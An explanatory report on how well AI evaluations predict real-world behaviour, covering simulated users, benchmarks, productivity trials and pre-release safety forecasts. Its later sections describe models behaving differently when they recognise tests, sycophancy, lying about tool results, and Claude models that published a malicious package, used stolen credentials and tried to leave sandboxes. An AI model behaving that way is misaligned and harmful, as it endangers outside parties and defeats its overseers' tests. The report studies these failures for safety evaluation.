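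New York's environmental assessment gave a range of 15.4 to 19.9%, but the two figures came from different tolls, so the range did not measure how wrong the model might be. The real result fell outside it. A planner could have given a separate range for each toll.

TRB also provides an outline for an archive of forecasts, so that later analysts can find the original prediction and, ideally, re-run the model. Agencies don't necessarily use these tools. Researchers had trouble finding old forecasts, which suggests that archiving was still uncommon when they assembled the database. Evaluations after opening have been more extensive for congestion charges than for new roads. Stockholm's trial produced almost 30 evaluation reports before residents voted, and the MTA must publish an evaluation of New York's toll after the first year and every two years from then on.

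## AI models: simulated users and benchmark tasks against real use

The traffic models for Stockholm and New York had to predict what drivers would do once driving cost more. Testing AI models is difficult for a similar reason, because the results depend partly on what users do. A *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, may be able to give the right answer but still be little help if the user leaves out an important detail or ignores the advice.

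Watching real people use a model is slow and expensive, so developers and researchers often rely on two stand-ins. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of automatically marked tasks, such as exam questions, or programming problems with tests that the code must pass. A *simulated user* is a second language model that is given a goal and some facts and plays the person in a chat with the model being tested. Like an organ simulator, either stand-in can have a level error or an effect error. It can also rank competing models in the wrong order.

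### Medical advice from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a team led from the University of Oxford (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users and benchmark tasks with real people. The study used ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain each scenario.

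Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS site. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 answers.

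The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. In a further 300 conversations, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each of the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

For naming conditions, the level error was at least 60 percentage points for the models alone and at least 26 for the simulated patients. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot, which implies a control success rate of at most about 48%. Both stand-ins scored above that, so comparing either with the control group would also have given the wrong direction of effect, suggesting that the models help people work out what is wrong. For the course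 of action, the models made no significant difference.

The transcripts help explain the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations with real people, often because they lacked information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. People also struggled to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in people's final answers. The models could also give different advice for similar descriptions. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

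The simulated patients varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores still gave some indication of which scenarios were hard. When Bean and colleagues used them to predict the scores of GPT-4o's real users, the slope was 0.33 (plus or minus 0.25). Most simulated scores were 0% or 100%, so real people did roughly 33 percentage points better in scenarios where the simulated patients always succeeded than in those where they always failed. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated.

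The exam benchmark was no better at predicting how real users would do. The team selected 236 items about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. The study provides little evidence on whether such tests rank models correctly, since it included only three models and their users' results were close together.

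These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The study was also partly a simulation, because the participants read about symptoms instead of having them. A real patient knows more about the illness than a script can include, but may also be frightened or in pain. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups sound, and the results show that a model's medical knowledge was a poor guide to how much it helped people.

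### Simulated customers

Simulated users are common in tests of *agents*, which are AI models that can take actions as well as talk. In the benchmark tau-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline or an online shop. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order. The agent can look up and change records but has to follow company policy. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome.

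Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8%, an overestimate of about 14 points.

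The simulated customers were too easy to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to supply order numbers and other details at once, so the agent didn't have to ask. Four models that developers had trained to imitate people or play roles were instead too hard to serve, giving success rates below 63.6%. The researchers attributed this to trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

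Automatic marking was a separate problem. People said that 71% of the conversations the program had marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it had passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. People can be wrong too, since a customer can't see the database and may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong order. But because of the disagreement, even the 63.6% doesn't measure how many customers would leave satisfied.

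Errors on individual tasks can also cancel out in an average. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on 18 of the shopping tasks, chosen so that it succeeded in exactly half of all attempts with simulated customers. With people in the United States, it succeeded in 45.2%, only about 5 points lower. But on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39% of the time.

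Part of the first gap probably comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. They ran each task only five times, and a task that failed all five might still succeed sometimes. If every success rate from 0 to 100% were equally likely beforehand, such a task would succeed about one time in seven on the next attempt. The same calculation gives 57% for a task that succeeded three times out of five, so selection explains only about 3 of the 21 percentage points between 60% and 39%.

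A company that relied on the score from the benchmark's single simulated customer would also not learn that its agent served some groups of people much worse than others. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was wider, at 52.1% and 33.4%, although the figure for speakers of African American Vernacular English comes from only 22 participants.

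An agent's success rate can depend on which model simulates the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same agent on all 115 shopping tasks with four different models as the customer, and its success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. Two companies that tested their agents with different simulated customers could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference between the agents.

### Lifelike users and correct rankings

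One remedy is to make simulated users more like people. *SWE-Together (2026)*, a benchmark for programming agents, includes a simulated user that passes for human fairly well. Four people looked at pairs of conversations and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Simulated customers can sound more human and still make a test less accurate. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused the human conversations from the 451-person study to check several ways of giving simulated customers a personality. With GPT 5.4 Mini as the customer, a method called PPol made it much harder for an AI judge to tell simulated customers from real ones, but raised the error in the agent's success rate from 9 to 22 percentage points. Their own method, CUE, reduced the error from 21 to 12 points with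 another model as the customer, but did not reduce it with GPT 5.4 Mini. A personality can change how demanding or cooperative a customer is, and so how hard the task is for the agent.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested quality checks for simulated users by deliberately introducing ten faults, including approving broken work, pursuing a different goal and favouring one agent. Three published sets of checks detected only five or six of the ten faults, and all three missed the favouritism. Their combined scores improved when simulated users approved broken work.

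The team's checks detected all ten faults, but the team had designed both the faults and the checks. Even so, some measures of realism improved when the team cut conversations short, because its ordinary simulated users talked for longer than real users.

Simulated users might still be useful if they ranked models correctly, even if the scores themselves were wrong. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine models on maths problems or documents. They then compared people's ratings of the models with ratings from simulated conversations, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship. With a basic simulated user, the correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the person's knowledge and writing style raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. This simulation cost less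 than 3% as much as using people.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would rank new models. The researchers extracted the profiles from the same conversations they were trying to reproduce, so the simulated user had information that an advance forecast would lack. They also calculated the correlation over 27 groups, splitting each model's results by problem difficulty or document type. If hard problems lower every model's ratings, the correlation rises even when the models are ranked in the wrong order. For documents, people rated all the models about equally except two weak ones, so a simulated user could do fairly well just by rating those two lower.

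Zhou, Hsu and colleagues provide a more direct check, with nine agents and a ranking based on about 1,000 separate real sessions for each. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which counts how many pairs of agents two rankings put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulated user scored 0.67, equivalent to putting 30 pairs in the right order and 6 in the wrong order. The simulated user with the highest overall quality score reached only 0.44, or 26 pairs in the right order. Guessing would get about 18 right. The same AI judge classified the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any quirk of that judge could have made the two rankings agree more than they should.

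These results support using simulated users to identify clearly weak agents, but not to choose between close competitors. One pair of conversations shows how a ranking can go wrong. A simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner and called both results "perfect", even though one agent produced the image files and the other only gave instructions for making them with a different program.

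### Code that passes the tests

The best-known programming benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from open-source software projects. As Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains, the model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a change, and a program then checks that the tests that failed because of the original fault now pass and that the tests that passed before still do.

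In real projects, maintainers decide whether to accept a change. They also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and leaves other features intact. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by AI, according to The Decoder. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

METR reported in a March 2026 note that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers don't always agree about what good code is, so METR also had them review human-written changes and adjusted for the ones they rejected. A benchmark score of 60% would therefore correspond to about 30% of problems solved to the maintainers' satisfaction.

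That is a large error in the level, but the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR therefore presents the result as a warning against reading benchmark scores too literally, not as a fundamental limit on what models can do. According to the summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the maintainers' verdicts may also have improved more slowly than the benchmark scores. If so, the benchmark got the direction of progress right but exaggerated its speed, though METR considers this evidence weaker.

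### Do AI tools save programmers time?

A benchmark can show whether a model solves a problem, but a company buying the model usually wants to know whether its staff will get more done. METR tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity (2025)*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers and two groups of experts had forecast the effect.

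| | Change in time per task | Effect error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | −43 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | −57 |
| Forecast by economists | −39% | −58 |
| Forecast of no change | 0 | −19 |
| Observed | +19% | – |

AI made the work slower, with a 95% interval of 2 to 39%. All three groups had predicted the wrong direction, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. One of the researchers pointed out, in a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the experts had known how experienced the developers were. Earlier studies, many of which used artificial tasks, had mostly found that AI saved time, and benchmark scores were impressive. Neither reliably predicted how AI would affect people working on large projects they knew thoroughly. Even afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

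The trial covered tools from February to June 2025, and its result should not be applied to current ones. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) estimated in a February update that AI now cut the time per task by 18% for developers returning from the first trial (95% interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and by 4% for new recruits (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no effect.

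METR considers these estimates unreliable because AI tools had become so popular that many developers declined to take part if they might have to work without them. AI may well help those developers most, in which case the true saving is larger.

Newer evidence from ordinary work points to a large gain in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI, and measured output in pull requests, which are packages of proposed code changes. By April 2026, the number per developer was about 1.8 times what it would have been without AI.

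A public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, much as the US heart rules gave doctors a reason to use more pumps. The researchers found little sign that developers did this. The number of files in each pull request stayed the same, and lines of code grew faster than pull requests did. Output also rose when each developer began using AI, not when the company announced its target, and took about nine months of use to double. Developers did work more, but their active days rose only 8%, from 14.1 to 15.2 a month.

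This study was not a randomised trial, so the developers who took up AI early may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their output. It also counted changes to code, while METR's trials measured how long a given task took. The two results don't conflict, since the models had improved a great deal in between. The expectation that AI would speed up programming was wrong for METR's sixteen developers in early 2025 but looks right for this company a year later.

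More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring developers' work. Across 22,000 developers, individual output had risen by May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of faults per developer had grown several times faster. A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed, so the damage to quality is not inevitable. But they had data from only one company and could not tell whether the additional bug fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in code written by AI.

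The size of the gain is disputed even at the companies that build the models. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implied each researcher's total output had more than doubled. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

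The first METR trial gave good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them, though surveys are easier to run than trials. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was under way, and twice as valuable a year later. METR staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates in the trial had been.

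## AI models: safety tests before release against behaviour after it

The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down. OpenAI made a more serious mistake with users' impressions in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the most widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

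OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model update. Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat and personality. Experts spent time talking to the model, and safety tests mostly covered what a malicious user could do with it. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. Some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

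The trial involved real people, unlike the earlier studies, which simulated patients and customers. It failed because it measured the wrong outcome. A user can enjoy flattery in one conversation and be worse off for it a month later. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial measured success partly by the same kind of ratings. The trial therefore partly tested whether the training had worked, much as the UK liver group's simulation gave cancer patients a share that the group had largely chosen in advance.

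OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when trial results were good, and give more weight to the experts' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. A sycophancy test should catch the same fault next time, but somebody has to think of each new fault before writing a test for it.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since developed a method that starts from ordinary use instead of a list of suspected faults. Three of its researchers published an early version in December 2025 under the name production evaluations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method more fully. The method is the closest thing in AI testing to a simulated allocation model, which replays past donors and candidates under new rules.

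The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove names and other identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour, and the team adds any it finds to a list. Another AI model, following fixed instructions, labels every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list, and the share of replies with a given label is the forecast. After the release, the team applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

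SRTR's simulators need a submodel to estimate how a surgeon would respond to an offer. The AI researchers can run the model whose behaviour they want to predict, but they hold the user's behaviour fixed, so their method doesn't show how people would change their questions once they had a better model. It also simulates only one reply per conversation, although early experiments with longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

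### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. The table shows nine of the 20 kinds, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
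| Claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | No change |
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Replay |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Replay |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Replay |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | No change |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |
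| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Replay |

The replay was most accurate for lying about tools, where the rate tripled almost exactly as forecast. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted a steep fall, but the real rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. The replay also failed to predict the rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance, one of the concerns that the GPT-4o update had raised.

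OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, so if the forecast was 10, the real rate would typically be about 7 or 15. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that nothing would change.

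The team had committed itself in advance to a stricter comparison with the no-change forecast. For each behaviour, the score is

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number with that fault. The loss is large when the forecast made the real count look very unlikely. The replay had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the two forecasts would have been almost level.

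Williams and colleagues point out that the replay had a smaller error than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less. Part of this difference comes from how the behaviours were grouped, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because they changed, and well on the rest. Nobody knows before a release which group a behaviour will fall into.

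The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. It then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. People deciding whether to release the model could have used only the first set, which did no better against the no-change forecast.

### Direction, and the old way of testing

The replay looks stronger than the tests OpenAI already used, which consist of difficult prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the team compared how well each method predicted whether faults involving disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, would become more or less common.

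| Correct direction | Replay | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts in the second row concern extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so they gave no prediction. In the other ten cases, the replay was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times, a smaller advantage for the replay than the 12 to 7 across all thirteen cases.

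To predict the direction of change, the team compared replays of the old and new models, as SRTR does with two sets of rules. Part of the error then cancels out. For harassment, the replays were too low by about 18 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 27 for GPT-5.4, so the error in the predicted change was only −8.5. This suggests correcting the prediction by scaling the old model's real rate by the simulated relative change. For harassment, that gives 54 per 100,000 instead of 36.5, much closer to the actual 63. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content, the correction reduces the typical error from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4, compared with 1.6 for predicting no change. The gain is small and comes from a single release.

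### Where the replay goes wrong

Williams and colleagues split each forecast error into two parts, as one can for an epidemic projection. They replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had actually had with it. Since the users' messages in this replay are the real ones, any gap between the replay and the real rate must come from the artificial setting. The gap between the replay and the original forecast must come from using older conversations.

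The artificial setting caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real setting perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and they have since changed this. If they are right, the next forecasts should be clearly better. Input drift, which made the lung forecasts much less accurate, mattered less here because the conversations were only months old and the models were similar, but a model with new abilities could attract quite different requests.

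The "observed" rates are also less reliable than a count of deaths on a waiting list. The same AI grader labelled the simulated and the real replies, so it would miss any fault it can't recognise in both, and the forecast would look accurate. For several kinds of deception, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, which may be harder to follow in future models. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who don't let OpenAI use their data.

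OpenAI says that the method can't measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. According to a replay that the team ran afterwards, it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. That was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT over these releases, so this one success is weak evidence of how many others the audit would catch.

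Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Tests using WildChat still identified the better of two models 64% of the time, so they are a weak check, but they don't depend on the company's own data.

Agents are harder to replay because an untested model that could act on live systems might cause the damage the test was meant to predict. For programming agents, OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the response to each command. At first, a third model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of similar commands and read-only network services.

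### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Unlike a simulated liver patient, an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a session came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour, and for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how its work was being overseen.

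| Sessions | Judged to be a test, when asked | Mentioned being tested, unprompted | Reasoned about oversight, unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

When asked, the model identified almost every test as a test, but it mentioned being tested far less often unprompted, at least in writing. Replay's clearest advantage over other tests is that it comes close to real use on all three measures, as expected, because the users' messages are real.

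A model can become more aware of being tested without anyone training it to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that during part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Safety training can increase this awareness further. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research says that some of o3's alignment training at least doubled it.

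Newer models show more signs of knowing that they are being tested. Apollo said that because GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a higher awareness of testing, its low rate of misbehaviour did "not provide substantial evidence" either way about its alignment, as quoted by the news site Transformer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November and quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and Apollo's objection applies to those scores too.

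### Does awareness change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests, and suppressed them. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested then fell from 80% to between 0 and 40%, and its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1 and 9%. The suppression may have affected the model in other ways too, but the result suggests that it originally scored 0% partly because it recognised the test.

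Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better, though. OpenAI found that o3 sometimes reasoned about how a test would be marked and then chose the wrong action, apparently because it had misjudged what the test rewarded. In one test, where the instructions said that a high score would prevent the model's release, reasoning about marking or oversight rose from 24% to 55% of attempts between the end of that stage of training and the release of o3, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, which tempted the model to falsify records, both fell almost to zero. OpenAI could not say whether the model had improved or had only stopped writing down such reasoning.

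A simple formula shows why the direction of the error matters. Let s be the share of sessions in which the model believes that its surroundings are artificial, a its rate of misbehaviour when it believes this, and b its rate when it doesn't. Then

misbehaviour = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose that s is 90% in a *sandbox*, a closed environment without access to real systems or users, and 5% in real use. For two invented models:

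| | a | b | Sandbox | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well when it suspects a test | 0% | 10% | 1% | 9.5% |
| Takes risks when it thinks nothing is real | 40% | 0% | 36% | 2% |

The sandbox greatly underestimates the danger of the first model and greatly overestimates that of the second. The second error also matters, because the 2% depends on the model recognising real systems as real.

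### Told it was a simulation

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the exercise connected.

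In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all run by security firms that scan new packages. The model then used login details from one of these systems to enter that firm's database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet it was using was simulated.

Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual results that the model had received during the incident, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. The model could recognise the evidence, but after hours of pursuing the task it explained it away.

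Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the cases as closer to operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic changed its view after further experiments. It restarted the Mythos 5 session just before the model settled on its plan and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The share of replies acknowledging that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. It gave up the plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live. A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain what the model did, and b in the formula was well above zero.

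The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a copy, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Its decision to stop may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the session at that point, the model stopped only about 5% of the time.

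These cases occurred in tests rather than customers' sessions, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the cases still allow a comparison between what a model did on real systems and what earlier tests had led its makers to expect.

### What the tests before release had found

Anthropic had already found milder forms of both faults in its tests. Earlier reports on its models described Claude Fable 5 finding excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview taking reckless steps to complete a task. The tests did not predict how far a model would go. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was real and others that it was simulated.

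Anthropic also had a faint warning about Mythos 5 itself. It had trained two versions, one with extra exercises that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more pleasant to use. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it gave users' approval more weight than its experts' unease. Both companies had clear evidence of what users would like but only weak evidence of what might go wrong.

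Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents. The table shows how often three models took at least one severely harmful action in the security exercise, and how often they tried to escape a sandbox in other programming tasks.

| | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

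These figures don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because an automated tester tried to provoke it and nobody knows how often users set an impossible task with unclear limits. Rankings also depend on the scenario. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other released models across the simulations, but in its chart an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to leave the sandbox more often (70%). Sonnet 4.6 did severe harm in only 27% of the security exercises.

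Whenever one of these three models did severe harm, it had correctly described at least some of what it met as fake. A simulation contains no real systems, so it can't show how often a model would mistake a real system for a fake one, but records of the incidents can. Anthropic gave the newer models the real sessions of Mythos 5 and the research model and asked whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 said yes about 65% of the time for one session and 79% for the other, far more often than Mythos 5, but it still failed to recognise a real system in at least a fifth of its answers. The newer models were reading other models' sessions, so they might judge their own differently.

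### What sandboxes are good for

Some dangerous behaviour can only be tested in a sandbox. A replay of a million ordinary conversations will probably contain no attempt to attack a company, and waiting for one after release is not an acceptable way to measure the risk. A sandbox test can still find the fault in time to correct it, even if the test exaggerates how often the behaviour would occur.

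Sandboxes are also useful for comparing two treatments of the same model. To see whether the omitted exercises mattered, Anthropic continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with more of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the half-trained model averaged 5.2. The copy with more exercises ended at 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The test may be too harsh or too lenient, but it was the same for both versions, so a constant error would not affect the difference between their scores.

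That reasoning fails if one version is better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test built after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Without the safeguards that users get, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A fall that large probably reflects some real improvement, but awareness of being tested had also risen between the two models, which may explain an unknown part of the fall. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

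Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, are a more convincing case. They concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do severe harm when they did. Both changes should carry over to real use for models that misbehave mainly when they conclude they are in a simulation.

OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying more than 54,000 of its own staff's programming tasks, and the model produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Because the tasks came from real work, they gave the model fewer signs that it was being tested. OpenAI can check how well the replay predicted later behaviour by applying the same labels to the work GPT-6 Astra has since done for its staff.
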